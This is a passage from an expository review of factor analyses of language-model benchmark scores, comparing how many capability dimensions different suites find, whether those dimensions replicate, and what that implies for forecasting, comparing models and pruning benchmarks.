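Much of the disagreement about the number of dimensions comes from using different rules to count them. Enough teams have used one of these rules, parallel analysis, that their results can be compared.

| Score table | Models | Columns | Dimensions by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish suite | 83 | 8 | 1 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 |
| Zhu's table | 96 | 12 | 1 |
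| Artificial Analysis | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 2 |
| Kearns's BIG-Bench Hard table | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |

Seven of the eight tables have one or two dimensions, and Kearns's has five. The number of dimensions tends to rise with the number of models, as expected. Kearns's count also reflects the choice to split one benchmark into 19 columns.

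Five of the eight results come from Holm and colleagues, who ran the same factor analysis on five collections of scores. Of the analyses covered here, theirs comes closest to directly testing whether suites need the same number of dimensions. Their own suite has eight tests, including questions from the Danish citizenship exam, news summaries, finding names in text, and judging the sentiment of tweets. The other four collections are HELM Lite, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and two versions of ScandEval, a suite for Scandinavian and related languages.

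Across the five tables, the first factor's share ranged from 77% to 97% and the second's from 3% to 19%. These figures probably exclude benchmark-specific variance, because the two shares add up to exactly 100% in three of the tables. Small tests could also have obscured a second factor in the Danish results, since one of the eight tests had 33 questions and another had 50. On a 33-question test, the score of a model that gets half the answers right has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

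Epoch AI also used parallel analysis and called its second component "borderline significant". Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the group filled each gap with a weighted average based on five similar cases. These filled-in values aren't independent observations, which makes the borderline result even less certain.

The studies that report three or more dimensions mostly used looser rules for choosing how many to keep. Ruan and colleagues kept three components because these covered about 97% of the variance and gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments. If their eight benchmarks had been standardized and each component's share of the variance had stayed the same, the eigenvalues of the second and third components would have summed to about 1.4. At most one of them could have exceeded 1, so the Kaiser rule would have kept no more than two components.

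Maimon and colleagues found eight factors by combining the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a target of 85% of the variance. In a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.4, so an eigenvalue above 1 is weak evidence of a real factor. But some of the eight may reflect real narrow skills, which have more chance to show up in 44 varied tasks than in six or eight. Parallel analysis of the same table would help to distinguish these skills from noise.

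The suites agree fairly well at the first level of replication. One dimension dominates, and strict rules for counting dimensions usually give at most one more.

### HELM's three factors and Ruan's three components

The second level concerns whether the same kinds of benchmark load on the same dimensions. None of the analyses in the table includes a congruence coefficient between capability factors from two independent suites. Maimon and colleagues report coefficients only between different analyses of their own data.

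HELM and the Ruan table both produced three dimensions, which could look like a replication. But the two sets are different.

| HELM factor | Nearest component in the Ruan table | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | General capability | The component averages all eight benchmarks, while HELM's factor leaves out most of the maths and truthfulness scores |
| Language modelling | None | The Ruan table has no tests of predicting text or spotting ungrammatical sentences |
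| Reasoning | Reasoning | GSM8K contributes to both, but HELM's factor also includes BBQ and TruthfulQA, and the component includes programming |
| None | Programming | HumanEval is not among the HELM benchmarks analyzed |

Ruan's table could not have produced a language modelling factor, and Burnell and colleagues could not have found a programming component that depends on HumanEval. These mismatches are gaps in the evidence rather than contradictions between the studies. The two "reasoning" dimensions are a fairer comparison, but they share only one maths benchmark and otherwise cover different tasks.

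The methods also differ, and PCA and an oblique rotation would give different-looking dimensions even with identical scores.

### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families. They ran each task with three prompts and averaged the results. Of the 44 tasks, 25 were multiple choice and 19 required written answers, which another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded. The rotation kept the eight factors uncorrelated.

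| Factor | Some of the tasks with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting paraphrases (0.86), film review sentiment (0.83), HellaSwag (0.79) |
| Entailment and bias | Whether one sentence follows from another (0.92), BBQ (0.73), MMLU (0.64), BLiMP (0.57) |
| Long documents | Questions in a conversation about a text (0.88), XSum (0.86) |
| Truthful instruction following | TruthfulQA, with written answers |
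| Specialist knowledge | BoolQ (0.84), medical exam questions (0.80), GSM8K (0.46) |
| Social and ethical judgment | Detecting toxic comments (0.38), MMLU (0.33) |
| Precision | Summaries of long stories (0.78), competition maths (0.49), GSM8K (0.39) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA (0.68), synthetic reasoning problems (0.42) |

Some of these factors are much better supported than others. The task with the highest positive loading on social and ethical judgment loads at only 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of that task's variance. On truthful instruction following, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, so this one model accounts for almost half of the factor's variance (5.2²/59). HELM's reasoning factor had the same weakness, with two models far ahead of the rest.

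The researchers also found that multiple-choice and other classification tasks mostly load on three of the factors, while tasks with written answers mostly load on three others. A model that often breaks the required answer format would do badly on many tasks of one type, which could produce a factor even if the models did not differ in skill. Using the same model to grade all the written answers could have a similar effect.

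Seven of the 44 tasks also appear among the HELM loadings given earlier, so we can check whether the two studies group them the same way.

| Benchmark | Main factor in HELM | Main factor in the 44-task study |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Comprehension | General language understanding |
| XSum | Comprehension | Long documents |
| BLiMP | Language modelling | Entailment and bias |
| BBQ | Reasoning | Entailment and bias |
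| MMLU | Reasoning | Entailment and bias |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Specialist knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | Reasoning | Truthful instruction following |

Seven benchmarks make 21 pairs. HELM puts the two benchmarks on the same factor in seven of these pairs, and the 44-task study does so in three. Only one pair, BBQ and MMLU, is grouped together in both. If the groupings were unrelated, the expected overlap would also be one pair (7 × 3 / 21).

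This test is rough, because a solution with eight factors will separate more pairs of benchmarks than one with three, so some disagreement is inevitable. Maimon and colleagues argue that their factors divide the broader abilities from earlier studies into finer ones. If this were the only difference between the studies, any two benchmarks on the same fine factor would also share a broad one. BLiMP does not fit this pattern, because it shares a factor with BBQ and MMLU in one study and with the text-prediction tasks in the other. The scoring may explain this, since the 44-task study asked models to classify BLiMP's sentences, which also required them to understand the question and answer in the right form.

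### Maths and common sense

HellaSwag's everyday scenes separate from GSM8K's maths problems in both HELM and the 44-task study. Huang and Gu found the same split in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Huang and Gu worked with metabench, a shortened test that, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe it, keeps about 3% of the questions from six benchmarks. Their factor model predicts whether each language model will answer each question correctly:

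log odds of a correct answer = question's intercept + sum of (factor score × question's loading)

The sum runs over the factors. With individual answers, researchers can test whether the questions in a benchmark measure the same ability, which they can't do with six averages. The method also allows for missing answers and gives a margin of error for each model's factor scores.

The three studies still disagree about TruthfulQA, which shares a factor with GSM8K in the HELM analysis but has a separate factor in the other two. The HELM result is weaker evidence because the two davinci models could have produced most of the correlation between the benchmarks.

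Even the split between HellaSwag and GSM8K may partly reflect difficulty. When many models score near the top of one benchmark or near the bottom of another, factor analysis can produce two factors from a single ability. A better test would compare easy and hard maths problems with easy and hard questions about everyday situations.

### A dimension linked to Claude models

Two analyses of newer models, one by Epoch AI and one by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, found a second dimension with Anthropic's Claude models at one end. Epoch AI's author first interpreted it as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and maths, then named it after Claude when a colleague remarked that it was simply Claude. The models at that end are similar in both analyses.

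| | Claude end | Opposite end |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two versions), 3.7 and 4, Opus 4 | GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4o-mini |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks | Office work, computer use, the game Factorio | Video and image questions, the hardest FrontierMath problems |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, models | Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Opus 4 and 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 nano, three small open models |
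| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, benchmarks | Coding, finding details in long texts | Web research, hacking, competition maths |

In both analyses, advanced maths is at the opposite end from Claude. The results for agentic tasks differ. Epoch AI's agent benchmarks are at the Claude end, but in the other study, web research and hacking, which also require many steps, are at the opposite end, so "agentic" is probably too broad a label for a dimension.

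The studies aren't independent either, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some of their scores from Epoch AI. Missing data may also have contributed. Two of the benchmarks at one end of their component are 2026 maths competitions, and the Claude models at the other end date from 2025 or earlier. Few of those models are likely to have scores on the competitions, so their positions depend heavily on filled-in values.

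Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the coding side of this component resembles the second and third components in the Ruan table. The match is loose because Ruan's second component groups maths with coding, whereas this one puts coding and competition maths at opposite ends.

### Whether suites rank models in the same order

The best evidence for the third level concerns overall rankings. The table compares scores from different sources, with 95% confidence intervals. Holm and colleagues published the first three intervals, and the others are approximations calculated from the number of models.

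| Ranking | Compared with | Shared models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish suite | HELM Lite | 12 | 0.5 (-0.2 to 0.8) |
| Danish suite | Open LLM Leaderboard | 15 | 0.5 (0.0 to 0.8) |
| Danish suite | Danish speakers' preferences | 18 | 0.8 (0.6 to 0.9) |
| Average of the eight Maimon factors | Chatbot Arena | 13 | 0.73 (0.30 to 0.91) |
| Average of the 44 Maimon tasks | Chatbot Arena | 13 | 0.86 (0.59 to 0.96) |
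| Three adapted psychological tests | Average of 11 standard benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 (0.50 to 0.97) |

The Danish suite resembles the English ones in having a dominant factor, but its overall ranking of models correlates with theirs at only about 0.5. The intervals are wide enough that the true correlations could be anywhere from zero to quite strong. The Danish factor may largely measure fluency in Danish, because models differ in how much Danish text they have learned from, and a model that reads Danish badly will do badly on all eight tests.

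A plain average of the tasks matched the Chatbot Arena ranking better than an average of the factors did. This isn't surprising, because an equal-weighted average gives a weak factor, such as social and ethical judgment, as much influence as general language understanding. A single task, answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, correlated with the Arena ranking at about 0.97. Maimon and colleagues picked it out afterwards from 44 tasks, so the figure is probably too high. Still, the result suggests that a good match with users' votes doesn't require the right set of factors.

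*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the source of the last row, adapted three tests for people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated closely with the standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the pattern test correlated with them at only 0.09. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, was 0.87 across six models. The samples are tiny, but if the result holds up, visual pattern-finding is an ability that the factor analysis of ten standard benchmarks could not have detected.

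All these comparisons concern overall scores or single tests. None shows that a narrower factor, such as reasoning, ranks models the same way in two suites.

### Forecasting scores outside the original suite

Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence at the fourth level. They fitted their curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The targets included four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they removed GSM8K from the inputs and lowered the compute limit to make the test harder.

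The three components predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. This supports the idea that a few dimensions from one set of benchmarks also apply to others. However, compute is a weak baseline when the models come from different families, and a single average of the benchmark scores would have been a stronger one.

The team published the curves in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. Four months later, they tested them on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The predictions for the tasks with sudden jumps held up well. Those for GSM8K were reasonable too, though less accurate when models answered without working through the problem first. This is stronger evidence than the original split, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit these models' scores.

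The team also tried GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, three benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Again, they predicted the larger models' scores more accurately from the components than from compute. These results appear under the heading of preregistration, but the team fitted new curves for them, so the predictions weren't fixed in advance. The results still test whether the old components are useful for new benchmarks.

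The choice of benchmarks probably made success more likely. The team left out MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from the original scores, and IFEval and MuSR because open models did too badly on them. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the specific factors for IFEval and MuSR moved in opposite directions with chat templates, so these two benchmarks would have been a better test of whether three components are enough.

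For agents, the team used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They held out the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, only GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and predicted their scores accurately from weaker models. HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts. That makes sense because the tasks often involve writing commands, but so few held-out models can't show which ability matters most.

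### BenchPress

BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed, predicts any missing score in a table from whichever scores a model already has. It first applies the logit transformation and standardizes each benchmark. It then estimates

score ≈ benchmark's level + model's level + (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂)

u₁ and u₂ describe the model, v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, and the fit penalizes large values of all four. BenchPress also gives each model an overall level, so it uses three numbers per model, although the researchers call it a two-factor method. The difference between its two factors and Ruan's three components is therefore smaller than it sounds.

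The researchers hid half of each model's scores and compared several ways of predicting the hidden scores. Ruan's observational scaling needs a complete set of input benchmarks, but more than three quarters of their table was empty, so they tried the method in two forms.

| Method | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's average score | 10.0 |
| Benchmark's average, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 8.2 |
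| Observational scaling, after filling the whole table | 12.2 |
| Observational scaling, with the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |

BenchPress outperformed Ruan's observational scaling, but this is weak evidence of whose dimensions are right, because BenchPress can use every score a model has while observational scaling uses only a fixed set. The researchers themselves say that Ruan's method is better suited to a different task, predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone. A fair test of the dimensions would give both methods the same complete table of scores and the same held-out benchmarks.

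The remaining error of 4.6 points is already close to the noise from differences in testing software, so a third or fourth factor might be real and still not improve the predictions. With consistent testing, the best number of factors could be higher.

BenchPress did nearly as well on new models. For each of 27 models, the researchers trained it only on data from before the model's release and gave it five of the model's scores. The median error was 4.8 points. The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues fitted to 48 earlier models worked less well on newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. They took this to mean that the newer models had moved within the existing set of skills, but the larger error could also mean that the old factors miss some of what distinguishes newer models.

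Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built separate tables from HELM and from Every Eval Ever, a large public collection of results, and report that BenchPress remains effective on both. So the same kind of model works in several suites, but this falls short of the fourth level because the method estimates new factors for each table. Reaching that level would require estimating factors from HELM and from another suite, then using each set to predict the same new benchmark for the same language models.

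### Agents and recent models

The older studies provide little evidence about the models people now use. The HELM sample ends in January 2023, and the Ruan table was complete by May 2024. Neither includes agent benchmarks among the scores used to find the dimensions. The Danish and 44-task studies cover some later models, but their tasks are also mainly questions and short pieces of writing.

Three analyses do cover agent work. Zhu's includes the four work benchmarks mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's includes computer use and office tasks, with models up to about GPT-5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's is the broadest, with coding agents, web research and hacking. Its newest models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 51 of its 84 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers have released stronger models since.

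All three analyses find a strong general dimension, so it isn't confined to exam-style questions or to models from 2023. All three also find that some agent benchmarks differ from maths or academic ones, but they divide the benchmarks differently. In Zhu's analysis, all four work benchmarks load on one factor. In Epoch AI's, computer use contrasts with vision and maths. In the third, web research groups with maths, and both contrast with coding. Running all the agent benchmarks from these studies on one set of models, with the same software and time limits, would show whether agent work forms one dimension or several.

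## What a failed or successful replication would imply

If a dimension from one suite fails to appear in another, there are at least four possible explanations besides the dimension never having been real, and an analyst can check for each of them.

### Five explanations for a failure

| Explanation | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The analysts made different statistical choices | The dimension appears in both suites when the same procedure is applied to both score tables |
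| The second suite has no benchmarks for the dimension | It appears when the analyst adds suitable benchmarks and runs them on the same models |
| The suites were run on different models | It appears when the analyst runs the second suite on the first suite's models |
| Scores are at the floor or ceiling | The relevant benchmarks barely separate the models, and the dimension appears when easier or harder ones replace them |
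| There is no stable dimension to find | It is still missing after the analyst has dealt with the other four, in a sample large enough to detect it |

Only the last explanation counts directly against the dimension. The others are problems with the comparison, and several can apply at once.

### A missing programming dimension

Suppose suite A has twelve benchmarks, four of them on coding, and an analysis of 80 models' scores finds a programming dimension. Suite B also has twelve benchmarks, but an analysis of 60 other models' scores finds only a general dimension.

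The statistics are a sensible first check because they require no new testing. Suppose suite B's second eigenvalue is 1.4 and the coding benchmarks are at one end of that component. As in the earlier example with twelve benchmarks, the Kaiser rule would keep the component and parallel analysis would drop it. If the two analysts used different rules, the suites may not disagree.

The next step is to count the coding benchmarks in suite B. If there are none, the failure is no evidence about programming. If there is only one, factor analysis will treat coding skill as part of that benchmark's unique variance, but the analyst can still estimate how much of that variance is more than noise:

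specific variance = reliability − communality

With a reliability of 0.95 and a communality of 0.70, a quarter of the benchmark's variance is consistent across sets of questions but not shared with the rest of the suite. That would be a good reason to add three more coding benchmarks and repeat the analysis.

If suite B already has several coding benchmarks, the problem may be its sample of models. The analyst can test this by removing the code specialists from suite A's sample and repeating the analysis. If the programming dimension disappears, as it did in the earlier example when only the Qwen1.5 models were left, it may be missing from suite B because that sample lacked code specialists.

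Floor and ceiling effects are easy to mistake for a real difference in structure. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the programming benchmark HumanEval correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, and Krakauer suggests that coding and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. However, MMLU-Pro is newer, so mostly recent models have scores on it, and the best of those already scored about 90% on HumanEval. A ceiling effect on HumanEval could produce the same low correlation. Chance could also have contributed, because only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that part of the analysis.

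Difficulty can also produce a spurious dimension. If suite A's coding benchmarks are its hardest ones, its "programming" dimension may only reflect difficulty. The analyst should then check whether the dimension still separates coding from non-coding benchmarks of similar difficulty. If it doesn't, its absence from suite B is the correct result.

Finally, suppose the analyst has ruled all this out by running both suites on the same 80 models, including code specialists. Every coding benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the general factor, so general ability alone would give any two of them a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Suite A's coding benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.80, but with suite B's at only 0.65. If the models are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from 0.50 to 0.76, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

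If suite A's programming dimension failed to replicate in suite B, that would be evidence against a broad programming dimension. Suite A's programming benchmarks would still have something in common, but it may be narrower than programming in general. For example, they might all involve writing short Python functions, while suite B's involve fixing bugs in large projects.

### What can produce agreement

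A replication may succeed because the two suites share benchmarks or because both samples contain models of very different sizes. The analyst can remove the shared benchmarks and adjust for model size.

Shared training data are harder to deal with. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer points out that this overlap could create positive correlations without any shared mechanism. Training data could also create narrower dimensions. A model trained on more medical text will tend to do better on medical questions in any suite, so a medical dimension could replicate almost perfectly while mainly reflecting how much medical text each developer collected.

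Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing a model to answer routine questions may not care where the model's knowledge came from. But the replication isn't enough to show that the model can reason about unfamiliar cases. Showing that would require new questions that need such reasoning and that the model can't have seen in training.

Even without these problems, a general factor can replicate when no single ability is responsible for it.

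### Thomson's overlapping abilities

Suppose there are forty small abilities that vary independently across models, such as knowing a rule of grammar or carrying a digit in addition. They come in four groups of ten, and each benchmark score is the sum of the abilities the benchmark uses.

| Group of ten abilities | Maths | Coding | Reading | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses | Uses | Uses | – |
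| 2 | Uses | Uses | – | Uses |
| 3 | Uses | – | Uses | Uses |
| 4 | – | Uses | Uses | Uses |

Every benchmark uses thirty abilities, and any two benchmarks have twenty in common. If the abilities vary equally, the correlation is

number of shared abilities / √(number in first benchmark × number in second benchmark)

which here is 20/30, or 0.67, for every pair. A general factor with a loading of 0.82 on each benchmark reproduces all six correlations exactly, yet none of the forty abilities affects all four benchmarks.

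This general factor would also replicate. The average of the four scores is proportional to the total of all forty abilities, since each ability counts three times. If a second suite also uses every ability equally often across its benchmarks, its average will rank the models in the same order. The near-perfect correlations between the general factors of human test batteries, described earlier, therefore don't show whether there is a single general ability.

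The idea comes from *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), which demonstrated it with dice. Thomson invented ten tests whose scores depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson and some students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 children. They then applied Spearman's check for a general factor. If there is only one common factor, the columns of the correlation table are proportional, so the correlation between columns should be close to 1 after correcting for sampling error. The dice passed with an average of 1.04, although no die counted towards more than half the tests.

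Thomson chose the arrangement of dice to get this result and acknowledged that it wasn't random. The experiment shows that overlapping abilities can produce what looks like a general factor, but not that they do so in people. Thomson also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson's theory restates Spearman's. In the later version of Thomson's theory, the mind contains many small "bonds", any of which can contribute to any test. If two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds at random, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). With proportions of 0.64 and 0.49, this is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, the same correlation that a general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give. Tredoux concludes that the bonds are general ability divided into parts.

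That is a good objection to the later version, but it is weaker against the dice or the forty abilities above, where each piece affects only some of the tests. The distinction also matters in practice, because improving the abilities in group 1 would raise the maths, coding and reading scores but leave the history score unchanged.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that, on this theory, the positive manifold is essentially a measurement artifact that would disappear if each test measured only what it was meant to. Researchers could partly test this on language models by rewriting benchmarks to remove shared demands, such as long instructions or a strict answer format, and checking whether the correlations between scores fall. They couldn't remove every shared demand, though, because it seems impossible to make a test that measures only one thing.

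### Mutualism

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities might start out unrelated and become correlated by helping one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more from a maths textbook, for example, and knowing some maths makes it easier to read about science. Their mutualism model adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

growth of ability i = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ) / Kᵢ

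Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose two abilities each have an M of 0.3. Solving the two equations gives final levels proportional to K₁ + 0.3K₂ and K₂ + 0.3K₁. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is (0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. A factor analyst would find a general factor, but it would be a result of growth, not its cause.

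Something like mutualism might happen in training, since a model that has learned to read well could get more out of the maths in its training data. But the limits on each ability, K, are probably already correlated across language models, because larger models can learn more of everything. Mutualism would therefore be hard to detect in a table of final scores.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could make two copies of each of several models, give one copy extra maths training and the other the same amount of extra general training, then compare them.

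| Explanation of the general factor | Expected effect of the extra maths training |
|---|---|
| A single ability affects every benchmark | Other scores rise only if the training improves that ability, and then they rise broadly |
| Benchmarks use overlapping small abilities | Scores rise on benchmarks that use the abilities trained, and not on others |
| Abilities help one another grow | Gains spread to other abilities as training continues |

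The results could still be ambiguous, because a model may lose other skills while it learns maths. But replicating the general factor in a tenth suite would do even less to distinguish between these explanations.

### A cause or a summary

These theories draw on a distinction that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* makes between two kinds of factor. A reflective factor represents a real attribute that causes the test scores, while a formative factor results from the scores, as a price index results from prices. The index is useful even though a rise in it doesn't make bread more expensive.

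The usual factor model is reflective, meaning that it treats the factor as a cause of the scores. A good fit does not establish that such a cause exists, since the forty abilities fit a one-factor model perfectly.

Krakauer tried to distinguish a statistical general factor from one produced by a shared mechanism, such as the neural network design that most language models use. Krakauer removed the first component within each of two periods and checked whether the leftover correlations between benchmarks stayed the same. Four of the six pairs kept the same sign, which Krakauer took as evidence of real trade-offs between abilities. But removing a component with nearly equal weights makes most leftover correlations negative anyway, as in Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, so chance alone would produce about four matches in six.

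Whether the general factor is an ability that causes the scores or only an index that summarizes them matters most when someone tries to change a score. Improving a general ability should also help on new tasks. But if the factor is only an index, a developer can raise it by training on the benchmarks' style of question without improving much else. Forecasts based on the index's old relationship to other tasks would then be too optimistic.

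### What the dimensions might be

Burnell and colleagues make the best case for treating factors as real abilities. Question answering, summarizing and judging sentiment look quite different yet load on the same factor, so a shared answer format is an unlikely explanation. Even before the factor analysis, correlations tended to be strongest between tasks that the first author had labelled as requiring the same ability. The factors also relate differently to instruction tuning, which supports the same conclusion. If the team is right, researchers should be able to predict a model's score on a new task from the abilities that task requires.

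That last prediction would be a better test than finding the three factors again. Researchers could write down the expected loadings of twenty new benchmarks before running them. Accurate predictions would be hard to explain if "comprehension" and "reasoning" were only convenient labels.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor is ability or achievement. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a harder challenge, in which a computer would take new intelligence tests written by experts, without its designers first adding data or algorithms to suit them. Ilić and Gignac say modern language models may meet this standard to some extent, because developers know that they shouldn't train on benchmark questions. But they note that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and think there may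 be more evidence for achievement than for intelligence.

A factor based mostly on exam questions may plausibly reflect achievement, or what models have learned. That wouldn't make it trivial, because learned knowledge is useful. Researchers could estimate how much of the factor is ability by testing how well it predicts performance on unfamiliar problems that require little knowledge.

Ruan and colleagues use components to forecast scores, so they don't need to settle any of this. Their case rests on how well the forecasts work, including those for models released after they published their curves. A component can produce good forecasts even if it mixes model size, training data and several abilities, but a developer can't learn from those forecasts which of these to improve.

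Critics of the whole search for a general intelligence ask what it adds. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate three assumptions: that AI systems should do well on many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. They accept only the first. On their view, evaluators can measure how general a model is by averaging its performance over the tasks that matter:

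generality = average score, with each task weighted by its probability in the intended setting

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains for two of the sports and fails at the third. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence", but the sports place incompatible demands on the robot. The third aims for good results across all three sports and needs no theory of athletic intelligence. Dhar and colleagues also compare several language models and find that those with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles aren't consistently the ones users prefer.

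Their approach suits someone who knows which tasks a model will face. A law firm could test ten models on its own work and ignore factor analysis. But someone has to choose the weights for a weighted average, and the average can't predict performance on untested tasks. Dhar and colleagues also propose a second measure, which treats a model as more general if its successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty. By itself, that measure would rank a model that solves only easy tasks above one that solves both easy and hard tasks, so it can't replace the average.

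These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different uses of the scores.

### What each use requires

| Use | What has to replicate |
|---|---|
| Predicting scores | The space that the factors span, and its relationship with the new scores |
| Naming capabilities | The loadings of individual factors, including on new benchmarks of the same kind |
| Comparing models | The loadings and intercepts, with factor scores precise enough to separate the models |
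| Dropping benchmarks | The ability of the remaining benchmarks to predict the dropped ones, for new kinds of models too |

Prediction requires the least agreement between studies. Suppose one team finds a general factor *g* and a factor *c* that contrasts maths with language, and predicts a new benchmark as 2*g* + *c*. A second team rotates the axes by 45 degrees and finds a maths factor and a language factor. Its forecast is 2.12 × maths + 0.71 × language, which gives every model the same predicted score even though the individual factors don't match. The forecast would get worse only if one team's factor space lacked a direction that the new benchmark depends on.

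Naming a capability requires two further kinds of evidence, which Kearns takes from psychology. The first, convergent validity, is that benchmarks meant to measure the same capability correlate with one another. The second, discriminant validity, is that they correlate less with benchmarks for other capabilities. The maths scores in Ilić and Gignac's table correlate with one another, but they correlate just as strongly with the other scores, so they show convergent but not discriminant validity.

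The names that benchmark suites give to capabilities can have legal consequences. Kearns notes that the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess partly through benchmarks. If two suites use "reasoning" for different mixtures of tasks, the choice of suite could affect how a regulator treats a model.

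The evidence is better for comparing models overall. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a total score on their twelve tests, so ranking models by total score mostly ranks them on that factor, whatever its cause. Comparisons on narrower factors need more care. If factor scores have a reliability of 0.79, the standard error of the difference between two models is √2 × √(1 − 0.79), or 0.65 standard deviations. The models would need to be almost 1.3 standard deviations apart for an analyst to be fairly confident which was better.

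Dropping benchmarks is the riskiest use, because the mistake may go unnoticed until later. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a small number of tasks for each ability could replace dozens. This would save money and is reasonable for a quick estimate of a model's overall level. But in their HELM data, the social bias benchmark BBQ correlates at 0.97 with the school maths benchmark GSM8K. A rule that dropped one of any two benchmarks with a correlation above 0.95 could discard the bias test and keep the maths test. As with TruthfulQA, the two davinci models may account for much of that correlation.

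Benchmarks that correlate highly can also differ in ways that matter. In Ilić and Gignac's table, HellaSwag and Winogrande correlate at 0.95, and Winogrande scores have a standard deviation of 13.8 points. Predicting Winogrande scores from HellaSwag with a straight line would leave a typical error of 13.8 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 4.3 points. Sampling noise from Winogrande's 1,267 questions would account for only about 1.2 points of that. Someone choosing between two models a few points apart would still need to run Winogrande.

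A benchmark that looks redundant for existing models may still be needed for new kinds of models. In the earlier example, an analyst who had only the Qwen1.5 models might have dropped HumanEval as redundant, and the shorter suite would have missed how CodeLlama differed. A safer policy is to run the shorter suite routinely and the full one on any model with a new design or training method. Benchmarks for bias, safety or other specific harms should stay in the routine suite even when other scores predict them well, because they are meant to catch the rare model that breaks the pattern.
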